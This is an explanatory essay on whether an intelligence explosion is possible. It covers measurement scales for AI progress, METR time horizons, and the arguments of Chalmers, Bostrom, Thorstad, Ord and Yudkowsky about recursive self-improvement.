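### Deutsch's claim that nothing lies beyond a human mind

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, believes that such a threshold exists, that humans have crossed it, and that there is no higher one. If he is right, a machine could be faster than a person and have more memory, but it could not understand anything that people could not in principle understand.

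In *David Deutsch*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked for the reasoning, which has two parts. The hardware part starts from the theory of computation. A brain is a universal computer, meaning it can run any program another computer can, given enough time and memory. Its only hardware limits are therefore speed and memory, and people could extend both with the same technology that a rival machine uses.

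The other part is about explanations. The astronomer Martin Rees speculated that aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answers him in *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage reproduced in the online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*. He argues that if Rees meant human brains are too slow or too small, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees meant something no amount of computing could fix, he was in effect saying that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch likens to an appeal to the supernatural.

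Deutsch can accept the dog argument, because a dog has the wrong program and running that program faster doesn't help. In the interview, Deutsch says that an ape could in principle have a fully human intellect after intricate changes to its neurons, which is very close to Vinge's rewired dog. The disagreement is about whether a superhuman machine could be to people as people are to dogs.

Patel doubted that anyone could easily expand a brain's speed and memory. Patel also asked how all humans could be universal explainers when more than a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level of an adult literacy survey, where people can't add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch attributed the low scores to what people had learned and wanted to learn rather than to their brains, and compared these people with a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to study. When Patel raised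 the similar IQ scores of identical twins who grew up apart, Deutsch answered that some unmeasured feature of how adults treat children could explain the similarity. These answers are less convincing than the original argument, but the exchange is about differences between people, so it doesn't settle whether any kind of intelligence is above the human kind.

Participants in the online discussion disputed the universality claim itself. One objection is that only a machine with unlimited memory is truly universal. A person can hold only so much in mind at once and may be unable to understand a theory too big to hold, so a limit on quantity becomes a limit on quality. A defender of Deutsch replied that people can make more memory whenever they need it. But notes on paper may not be enough for understanding. Another participant said that, with an endless notebook and endless time, they could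 work out the value of an enormous mathematical function by following the rules, without understanding the answer at all.

A further objection is that nobody could discover a counterexample. If there are ideas that no human can think, no human can name one.

Much of what a person can do in principle would take far longer than a lifetime. *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, another page from the reading group, raises the puzzle that a person with a pencil can carry out the steps of any computer program, only very slowly, so a quality superintelligence might just be a very fast one. A person writing down one step a second, without sleep, would need almost 32 years to copy what a computer performing a billion steps a second does in one second. If Deutsch is right, quality gains above the human level are impossible in the strict sense, but this doesn't affect Bostrom's practical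 sense.

If Deutsch is right, an intelligence explosion could still happen, but it would consist of gains in speed, memory and numbers, which might be enough to leave unassisted people behind. Bostrom starts from the opposite view but reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that each form of superintelligence is directly good at different tasks, but each could in time build the others, so all of them could indirectly achieve the same things. Sped-up human-level researchers, unlike sped-up dogs, could invent a cleverer machine, provided that human-level research is enough to do it.

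### Getting better at AI research and at little else

So far, "intelligence" has meant a single ability that can be higher or lower. But AI systems have many abilities, and only some of them matter for making better AI. Cunningham and colleagues' economic model therefore separates narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce value in the rest of the economy.

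Better algorithms raise both narrow and broad capabilities. The narrow capabilities then help researchers find still better algorithms. The broad ones don't contribute to that research in this version of the model, so they don't appear in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency. An AI system could therefore improve at AI research at an increasing pace while its usefulness to a hospital or a law firm rose slowly.

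Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much each efficiency gain improves them, and on whether that effect shrinks over time. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles in one year, quadruples in the next and grows eightfold in the third. If the elasticity of broad capability with respect to efficiency stays at 0.5, broad capability grows by 41 percent, then 100 percent, then 183 percent. If the elasticity instead drops to 0.25 in the second year and 0.125 in the third, the growth is 41 percent, 41 percent and 30 percent. Cunningham and colleagues call the percentage change in this elasticity for each 1 percent rise in efficiency a "superelasticity". If the superelasticity is negative enough, broad capability doesn't accelerate even when efficiency does.

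They think it could be negative because of data. An AI system can practise on problems such as making a program run faster, because it can find out at once whether it succeeded. Many practical jobs have no such quick check, and examples of good work may be scarce. Cunningham and colleagues add that computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization tasks.

They also call the clean division between narrow and broad a strong simplification. An acceleration in AI research would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and this would have real but very uneven economic effects. Skill at easily checked tasks might eventually carry over to harder-to-check tasks.

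The reverse can happen too, with AI becoming more useful without getting better at improving itself. Walsh pointed out in 2016 that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had greatly improved speech recognition, but better speech recognition did nothing to improve deep learning. Human researchers still had to do that. Present-day coding systems are different because AI research also uses the programming skill that their makers sell.

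Everyday experience of AI can be misleading when judging an intelligence explosion. Customers might see little change in a chatbot while progress inside a laboratory accelerates rapidly. Even a company that reports huge gains in its research speed might have products that improve only modestly.

### A labour explosion

Many recent models leave out quality. In them, algorithmic efficiency grows, and AI labour equals the compute available for research multiplied by that efficiency. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers. After ten doublings of efficiency, the same chips can run 1,024,000 of them, each as able as the original 1,000. The company could instead use some of the saved compute to train a more capable AI, but these models don't include that option.

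In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls growth in the number of workers a "labour explosion". This is essentially the population explosion in Chalmers's footnote. Counting workers avoids the very difficult problem of measuring intelligence. Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec had done the same decades earlier, in models where AI workers speed up the improvement of computer chips.

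Ord thinks such models give a lower bound on what could happen, but the main example, a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, assumes that AI can already do research as well as a human. If AI can't do some parts of the research, a million copies can't do them either, and the model may overestimate what could happen. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard model of research adds up researchers, so it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible and uses a model in which more labour can't substitute for a wider range of achievable research tasks, or vice versa.

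Having many copies of a system attempt a problem helps only if each copy has some chance of solving it. If that chance is one in a thousand, a thousand independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing a solution, as long as someone can recognize it. But copies of the same system tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts may be far from independent.

### One research team, changed in different ways

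A hypothetical example shows how these gains affect the next round of improvement. Copies of one AI system work as a research team to build that system's successor. They spend 30 weeks on separate tests and pieces of code, work that any number of researchers could share. They spend another 20 weeks on a chain of reasoning, which extra researchers can't shorten because each step depends on the one before. The final training run takes 10 weeks on the available chips.

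The successor will be 20 percent more efficient, and the company will use this gain to run 20 percent more copies in the next round. A much better design would double efficiency, but it depends on a mathematical problem that no member of the team can solve. The last column of the table assumes that the next round involves the same work and is just as hard.

| Change to the team | Weeks to build the successor | Gain in efficiency | Weeks for the next round |
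|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 20% | 55 |
| Ten times faster | 15 | 20% | 14.5 |
| Ten times larger | 33 | 20% | 32.5 |
| Can solve the problem | 60 | 100% | 45 |
| Learns tax law | 60 | 20% | 55 |

The faster team finishes in a quarter of the time, not a tenth, because the training run takes as long as before. More speed would help little, since even an infinitely fast team would have to wait 10 weeks for it. The larger team shares out the separate jobs but then gets stuck on the chain of reasoning. The team that can solve the problem saves no time at first, but afterwards the company can run twice as many copies.

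Over 60 weeks, the faster team completes four rounds. If each round raises efficiency by another 20 percent, the team ends up at 2.07 times its starting efficiency, slightly ahead of the team that solved the problem, so speed has fully made up for the missing ability. But if each gain is half the previous one, the four rounds together raise efficiency by only 42 percent, and the cleverer team is well ahead.

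So the value of speed depends on how many good ideas are already within the team's reach. Faster or more numerous researchers work through those ideas sooner. More capable researchers can reach additional ones, though perhaps not many, because a system that solves one problem might get stuck on the next. The tax lawyers affect the next round only if the company earns enough from their advice to buy more chips.

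## Whether intelligence can be measured on a scale that explodes

Saying that a machine's intelligence has doubled makes sense only if intelligence has a scale with a fixed unit and a true zero. Length has both, so a plank that doubles in length doubles in both inches and centimetres. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales have no true zero, so when a room warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, its temperature doubles in Celsius but only rises from 50 to 68 degrees in Fahrenheit.

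*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Ord, separates two difficulties in measuring intelligence. The first is that people disagree about what intelligence is, and therefore about which of two AI systems has more of it. The second is that even an agreed ranking doesn't determine what numbers to give the systems. If one system is better than a second, which is better than a third, scores of 3, 2 and 1 fit the ranking, but so do 1,000, 10 and 1. Ord thinks far fewer people have noticed the second problem, which affects even chess, where nobody disputes what counts as playing better.

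### Chess progress on three scales

Researchers usually rate chess programs in Elo points. The statistical model behind Elo gives each player a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. An Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, scaled to resemble an older rating system. With the usual constants, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The table shows a hypothetical program that gains 400 points every ten years and plays an opponent whose rating stays at 2,000, ignoring draws.

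| Year | Elo rating | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 20 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 30 | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but progress is linear in Elo points, exponential in the odds, and slowing towards a ceiling in the share of games won. Ord complains that papers contrast chess with other fields because AI supposedly improves only linearly at chess, when they could just as well call that progress exponential.

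The logarithm of any exponentially growing quantity grows linearly. Suppose A starts at A₀ and doubles every year, so after t years A = A₀ × 2^t. Its base-2 logarithm is log₂ A = log₂ A₀ + t, which rises by 1 each year. The series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

This weakens a sceptical argument made by the philosopher Thorstad in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Thorstad asks anyone who thinks intelligence has grown faster to supply a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth. The odds of winning are such a measure for chess and Go, but this doesn't much help the case for an intelligence explosion, because the same conversion would make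 any steadily rising score exponential. Choosing between the scales requires knowing what a gain on each does, such as how much it speeds up the design of the next machine.

Thorstad is more convincing about how much growth some arguments seem to require. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad asks anyone who accepts that figure to say which notion of intelligence makes it true, and why more intelligence of that kind should proportionally increase the ability to design intelligent machines.

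The second demand is much harder to meet. If we define intelligence as the number of transistors, it has already grown 33-million-fold without an explosion, and a further thousandfold increase would be no reason to expect one.

### What survives a change of scale

Suppose an AI system scores 1, 2, 16, 512 and 65,536 in successive years. Its score grows by 100, 700, 3,100 and then 12,700 percent a year, which is faster than exponential. The base-2 logarithms of the same scores are 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16. From the second year on, these grow by 300, 125 and then 78 percent, so the percentage rate is falling. Whether growth is faster than exponential therefore depends on the scale as well as the machine.

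Singular growth is different, because if A passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm. In base 2, log A passes 10 when A passes 1,024, and it passes 100 when A passes a 31-digit number. A singular quantity passes both before the date. The reverse also holds, because log A can't grow without bound unless A does. Ord calls two measures "similar" if unbounded growth in either implies unbounded growth in the other. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, the other has one on the same date.

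Only the claim that intelligence would reach infinity doesn't depend on a choice between similar scales, and hardly anyone believes it. People do seriously argue about self-sustaining acceleration, but that requires a rising percentage growth rate, so it has no definite meaning until someone picks a scale.

Algorithmic efficiency partly avoids the problem because compute has countable units, so no one can redescribe a doubling of efficiency as a 10 percent gain without measuring something else. But efficiency may not be similar, in Ord's sense, to intelligence. Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would make today's kind of AI good at everything, since performance might level off on tasks where a computer can't check the answer. Efficiency could then go to infinity while a broader measure of intelligence stayed finite.

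### When infinity only means "no mistakes"

Engineers often describe a machine by its mean time between failures, the average time it runs before something goes wrong. Ord uses this measure to show that a quantity can go to infinity without anything strange happening. Suppose an AI system does one kind of office task correctly 90 percent of the time and improves by one percentage point a month. For simplicity, the table counts tasks instead of hours.

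| Month | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | no finite value |

The last column is a clear example of singular growth, but in month 10 the system only stops making mistakes at this kind of task, as pocket calculators did with addition long ago. Reaching 100 percent is not paradoxical, although many real systems never quite do.

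When Karl Schwarzschild published a mathematical description of a black hole in 1916, it contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this was a "coordinate singularity", an infinity that comes from how something is measured and disappears in a different system of coordinates. The infinity at the centre of the black hole remains whichever coordinates are used. Ord suggests asking which kind any predicted AI singularity would be.

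Hutter made a similar point with chess in *Can Intelligence Explode?* If perfect play is assigned an intelligence of 1, a program whose intelligence I rises steadily to 1 does not explode. But on the scale 1/(1 − I), the same program's intelligence goes to infinity as it reaches perfect play. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a small step on it is a small improvement wherever it occurs.

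A change of scale can also turn scores that level off into scores that grow without limit. In the earlier series, the machines score 100, 110, 115 and 117.5 and never reach 120. If we instead score each machine as 20 divided by its distance from 120, the scores become 1, 2, 4 and 8.

### METR's time horizon

The time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025, is the best-known attempt to measure general AI progress in a familiar unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI system then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent. It describes how hard a task the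 AI can do, not how long the AI can work. AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

The length of a system's time horizon depends heavily on the choice of 50 percent as the success rate. METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50 percent horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a system with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours has an 80 percent horizon of 10 hours and a 99 percent horizon of 24 minutes. METR doesn't report the 99 percent figure because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

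With β still at 1, the formula gives a system with an eight-hour horizon a 50 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task. A horizon of 80 hours raises the chance to 91 percent and one of 800 hours to 99 percent. As the horizon goes to infinity, the chance goes to 100 percent. Ord therefore compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at tasks like METR's, however long, but it might still be uncreative or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Ord also doubts that a rising horizon would by itself shrink the generation time towards zero, since the horizon measures duration, not speed.

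For now the horizon is finite but growing fast. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. The new task set includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The update also covers tests of judgment, where the results were less impressive. METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

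The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people thirty minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If AI ability rose steadily on Fithian's difficulty scale, the time horizon would rise rapidly through the range where difficulty barely changes, then more slowly. Someone looking only at the horizon might wrongly conclude that AI progress had accelerated and then stalled.

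The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons themselves are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the times, about as large as the differences between individual people, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number does not affect the doubling time, but an error that grew with task length would. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such bias, which would arise if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people.

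### Scores that can't go to infinity

Some measures of intelligence have a maximum. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and a numerical reward, so a chess game is one and a coin-guessing game is another. The agent's score is

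Υ = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

where V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, which may not exceed 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Suppose there were only three, with K equal to 1, 2 and 3. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent with expected rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 would score 0.5, and even a perfect agent could score no more than 0.875.

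Breadth matters a great deal on this scale. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher.

The full scale runs from 0 to 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and always picks the action with the best expected result, has the highest score. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real machines can approach its score but never reach it. Hutter notes that, at face value, this makes an intelligence explosion impossible, but he does not conclude that it is. Humans might be so far below the maximum that the climb towards it would look like an explosion to them. Hutter also suggests that a tiny lead near the top could decide who survives or holds power. A mild example from the chess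 table is that a program that wins 99.9 percent of its games loses a tenth as often as one that wins 99 percent.

The maximum also comes partly from how Legg and Hutter built the measure. They capped the total reward in each environment so that they would not have to choose how much less a distant reward should count than an immediate one. The design of a measure can produce a maximum, just as it can produce an infinite value.

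This affects Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion. In reply to a critic, he points out that he defined his series of machines so that each exceeds the last by at least some fixed amount. If that amount is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the series can have at most 100 steps, but on a scale like Elo it could go on forever. Chalmers says the argument may depend largely on the "structure of intelligence space", and he was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on it.

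In practice, nobody can measure a machine's universal intelligence directly, because there is no general way to compute K. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the definition into a usable test is not straightforward. The weights are also disputed. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. Changing the weights could reverse the ranking of two agents that are good at different things.

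### Whether there is one thing to measure

In a 2019 paper that both Ord and Thorstad discuss, the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge and its experience. Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same standard at a new game, one after 10,000 practice games and the other after a million. A test of skill would rate them equal, but by Chollet's definition the first is much more intelligent. An AI system could therefore improve enormously on METR's scale through more training without becoming any more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

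Other critics doubt that general intelligence is a single quantity. Results for current AI give them some support. METR (2026) reports that time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' vision is poor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Any overall score has to average such results, so it depends on how much weight each task gets.

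Thorstad grants the concept of general intelligence for the sake of argument, since many AI researchers are happy to use it, and notes that Chalmers's argument may not need it. Chalmers himself makes this point to critics who think that AI will lack some essential part of human intelligence. If that part is understanding, he says, "intelligence" in his argument can be read as "understanding", and systems with more understanding will still be able to create systems with even more. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be distorted by their human point of view. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

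The most useful way to restate Good's argument is in terms of the ability to design AI systems, which is the only ability it needs. This avoids the dispute over general intelligence, but it limits the conclusion to that one ability and still leaves the problem of how to measure that ability with numbers. Chalmers argues that small differences in design ability can lead to large differences in what people design, and compares Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that it isn't obvious why anyone should call the difference in ability between them small.

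Design ability can be measured by the time a system takes to do a given piece of AI research. If one system needs 20 weeks and its successor needs 10, the successor is twice as fast at that work, whatever unit of time is used. But this comparison works only for research that both systems can do. If the new system solves a problem in six months that the older one could never have solved, the improvement can't be expressed as a number of doublings in speed.

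## Philosophical arguments for and against sustained acceleration

Good gave no reason to think that each improvement in a machine would be large enough to bring about the next. Several writers have tried to give one, and others have argued that they failed. An argument of this kind might show that sustained acceleration is possible, even if very unlikely; that it is likely; or only that one side has to produce more evidence before anyone should believe its claim.

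### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers expanded Good's few lines into an argument with three premises. In it, "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" means one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
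3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Here "before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every premise is also conditional on "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Lack of ability doesn't count as a defeater, because if it did, the conclusion would mean little more than that AI++ will arrive unless something prevents it.

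Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom objected to the second argument that intelligence may have evolved on very few planets, by extraordinary luck, and that anyone who asks the question must live on one of them. In his reply to commentators, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on brain simulation.

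Premise 2 depends on how people first make AI. People can already reliably produce human-level intelligence by having children, but there is no obvious way to improve that method to produce geniuses. Simulating a brain has a similar drawback, because even a perfect simulation is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is more promising, because a better learning algorithm or more training should produce a better system. Chalmers expects that the first AI will either come from a method that people can easily improve or help them find one. The premise requires only a modest improvement, enough to surpass the most intelligent human.

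Premise 3 describes the explosion itself, and the argument for it is essentially Good's. Each machine designs a successor that exceeds it by at least as much as it exceeded its own designer, and this repeats until the machines reach AI++. The argument works only if extra intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in design ability, which is the proportionality thesis.

### What the proportionality thesis requires

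The table shows four series of machines, assuming that intelligence can be measured on a scale on which it can double. Human designers have an intelligence of 1, and the first machine in each series has an intelligence of 1.1.

| Size of each gain | First three gains | After 50 machines | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 10%, 10%, 10% | 117 | none |
| 98% of the last | 10%, 9.8%, 9.6% | 22 | about 130 |
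| 90% of the last | 10%, 9%, 8.1% | 2.64 | 2.65 |
| Half of the last | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 1.21 | 1.21 |

In the top row, the thesis holds and intelligence compounds without limit. The bottom row is Chalmers's own example of how the thesis could fail. In that example, machines never exceed human intelligence by more than about 21 percent, no matter how many successors are built.

The two middle rows show that how quickly returns diminish matters more than whether they diminish. When each gain is 98 percent of the last, the thesis is false at every step, yet the machines can still become about 130 times as intelligent as people. Chalmers suggests a hundredfold increase as a possible standard for AI++. He also points out that the thesis only has to hold until machines reach that level, which takes 49 steps at 10 percent a step.

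Even the top row doesn't show self-sustaining acceleration. If every machine takes a year to design, intelligence grows by 10 percent every year, which is exponential growth. For progress to accelerate, later machines must also take less time to design. If design time is inversely proportional to intelligence, the first machine takes a year, the second 0.91 years, the third 0.83 years, and infinitely many fit into 11 years, which makes the growth singular. Chalmers argues that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the brain, which would make every step quick, but not necessarily quicker than the last.

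Chalmers offers thin evidence for the thesis, mainly the comparison between Turing and an average person and a guess that a 10 percent gain would lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 percent. A teacher in the audience at Berkeley proposed a parody that is a good test of the argument. In the parody, a superteacher teaches better than any existing teacher. Because training teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

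Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10 percent better than another won't necessarily produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain may bring diminishing returns. This reply is sound, but it denies a proportionality thesis for teaching, so anyone who accepts the thesis for AI design has to explain why AI design is different.

Chalmers claims only a "prima facie case", meaning one that stands until someone answers it, and that seems about right. The argument makes an explosion look possible and shows which premises opponents could deny, but we would need better evidence for the proportionality thesis to conclude that an explosion is likely.

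### The same argument without "intelligence"

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume intelligence is one thing. It uses two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, in that a system with more G is proportionately better at creating systems with G. H is an ability people care about, and a large enough rise in G always produces some rise in H. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If people can build a system with more G than they have, then G explodes and H rises with it.

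The link between G and H can be quite weak. If G grows 10 percent per step and a hundredfold rise in H requires a thousandfold rise in G, the process takes 73 steps, instead of the 49 it would take if H rose in proportion to G. The link can also be indirect. For example, being good at design probably doesn't make a machine happy, but it may help the machine create happy machines.

This version makes it easier to see what could go wrong, and Chalmers sorts the possibilities into three kinds.

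- **Structural obstacles** keep G from amplifying itself. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or returns might diminish.
- **Correlation obstacles** keep H from following G. Programming ability might explode while the ability to solve scientific or social problems barely rises.
- **Manifestation obstacles** are the defeaters, which include disasters, shortages of resources and decisions not to build the next machine.

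Chalmers thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had just reached the upper limit, and he takes diminishing returns more seriously. Another structural worry is that step-by-step improvement could reach a dead end, as a walker who only goes uphill can get stuck on top of a small hill. Chalmers answers that a designer can spot a better design that is far from the current one and move straight to it. He considers a lack of motivation the most likely defeater, either because people choose not to build AI+ or because AI+ systems see no benefit in creating successors.

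If the best possible algorithms were only a little better than human ones, Chalmers would argue from speed and numbers instead. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and considers it at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. Such a being would transform the world, but the example describes a very high speed rather than a rising one, so it doesn't support sustained acceleration.

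### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has an equation for the speed of improvement. In the form that Thorstad gives, it is

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit. If a team supplies 12 units of effort a month and each unit of intelligence takes 4, intelligence rises by 3 units a month.

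The equation could hardly be false, because it follows from what "recalcitrance" means. Everything depends on how the two quantities change as the system improves. In Bostrom's best-known example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold shortly before month 18 and reaches infinity at month 18. These figures follow from four assumptions:

- At the start, the AI contributes as much design effort as its human developers.
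- The developers' effort stays constant, while the AI's effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, I.
- Recalcitrance is 1/I, so improvement gets easier as the AI gets more intelligent.
- The developers alone would double the AI's intelligence every 18 months.

With I equal to 1 at the start and t in months, they give

dI/dt = (ln 2 / 18) × (1 + I) × I

and the solution is

I / (1 + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18)

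At 7.5 months the right-hand side is about 2/3, so I is 2. At 18 months the right-hand side is 1, so no finite value of I satisfies the equation.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about recalcitrance. In the next table, only that assumption varies, and every case starts at the same speed.

| Recalcitrance | Intelligence after 18 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | no finite value | no finite value |
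| Stays constant | 3 | 7 |
| Rises in proportion to I | 2.1 | 3.1 |

Bostrom supports the 1/I assumption with history. He supposes that systems have doubled in capacity about every 18 months, in line with progress in chips and software, while the effort behind them stayed roughly constant. If so, each added unit of intelligence took less effort as the total rose. Thorstad disputes both suppositions. The effort needed to keep chips improving rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, by one economic estimate, and he argues that intelligence did not grow in step with chips. If he is right, recalcitrance has been rising, and the bottom row is a better guide than the top one.

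Bostrom has five other reasons to expect low recalcitrance, at least for a while. Three are that engineers could quickly improve the first brain simulations, give an AI more to read, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but thinks they support only limited gains. An AI could absorb the whole Library of Congress, for instance, but humanity already has that library, and it "has only taken us so far". The other two are that a single missing insight might be enough, or that an AI's general reasoning might become good enough for it to improve itself rapidly. Thorstad thinks these merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

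*Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a post for the *Superintelligence* reading group, also found the chapter's case for a faster takeoff weak. The post treats unused stocks of hardware and knowledge as one-off gains that developers have probably used up already, so the argument depends on an enormous rise in optimization power. Bostrom's example therefore shows that improvement can keep accelerating if it gets easier as it goes along. The formula doesn't show that AI improvement gets easier in this way, so it gives little support to his view that a takeoff lasting between minutes and years is likely.

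### Yudkowsky's evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky looks for evidence in a case where intelligence did increase. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he applies a nuclear reactor's multiplication factor, k, to thinking and asks how much further improvement a given improvement leads to. He outlines three possible futures.

If k is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". This could happen if useful improvements are so hard to find that the improvement gained is only the logarithm of the work done. With base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work would yield 3 units of improvement. Adding those 3 units back makes 1,003 units of work, which would yield 3.0013 units of improvement, so the process would nearly stop after one round.

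If k is slightly above 1, AI joins the world economy as one more source of useful work, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes this view roughly to Hanson. If k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, an explosion follows, because an AI can reinvest its gains in better software or rented computers without waiting for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky thinks the third future is the most plausible, largely because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans was, if anything, shorter than the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier human relative, to *Homo erectus*. It should have taken far longer if brains had become drastically harder to improve as they got better.

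Brain size provides a second clue. A human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same thinking on 19 percent. If more thinking had been of little use, such mutations would have led human ancestors to evolve smaller brains and use the energy for something else. Instead, brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that improvements in how the brain worked made additional brain tissue more valuable, which is the opposite of what someone expecting a fizzle would predict.

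Evolution produced human intelligence despite being a very inefficient designer. In a population of half a million, a mutation that improves fitness by 3 percent has only a 6 percent chance of spreading to everyone, and takes about 875 generations if it does. Every intermediate form also has to work, which is probably why wheels are so rare in nature. Engineers can plan a whole wheel before making one. Yudkowsky therefore expects improvements to be at least as easy for engineers as they were for evolution, although evolution has a long head start.

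He calls the final step in the argument "folding in". Natural selection improved human brains from outside, but smarter brains did not make natural selection more effective. People later invented writing, science and computers, but they couldn't use them to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its intelligence to improve its intelligence, so progress that was steady under outside pressure should accelerate.

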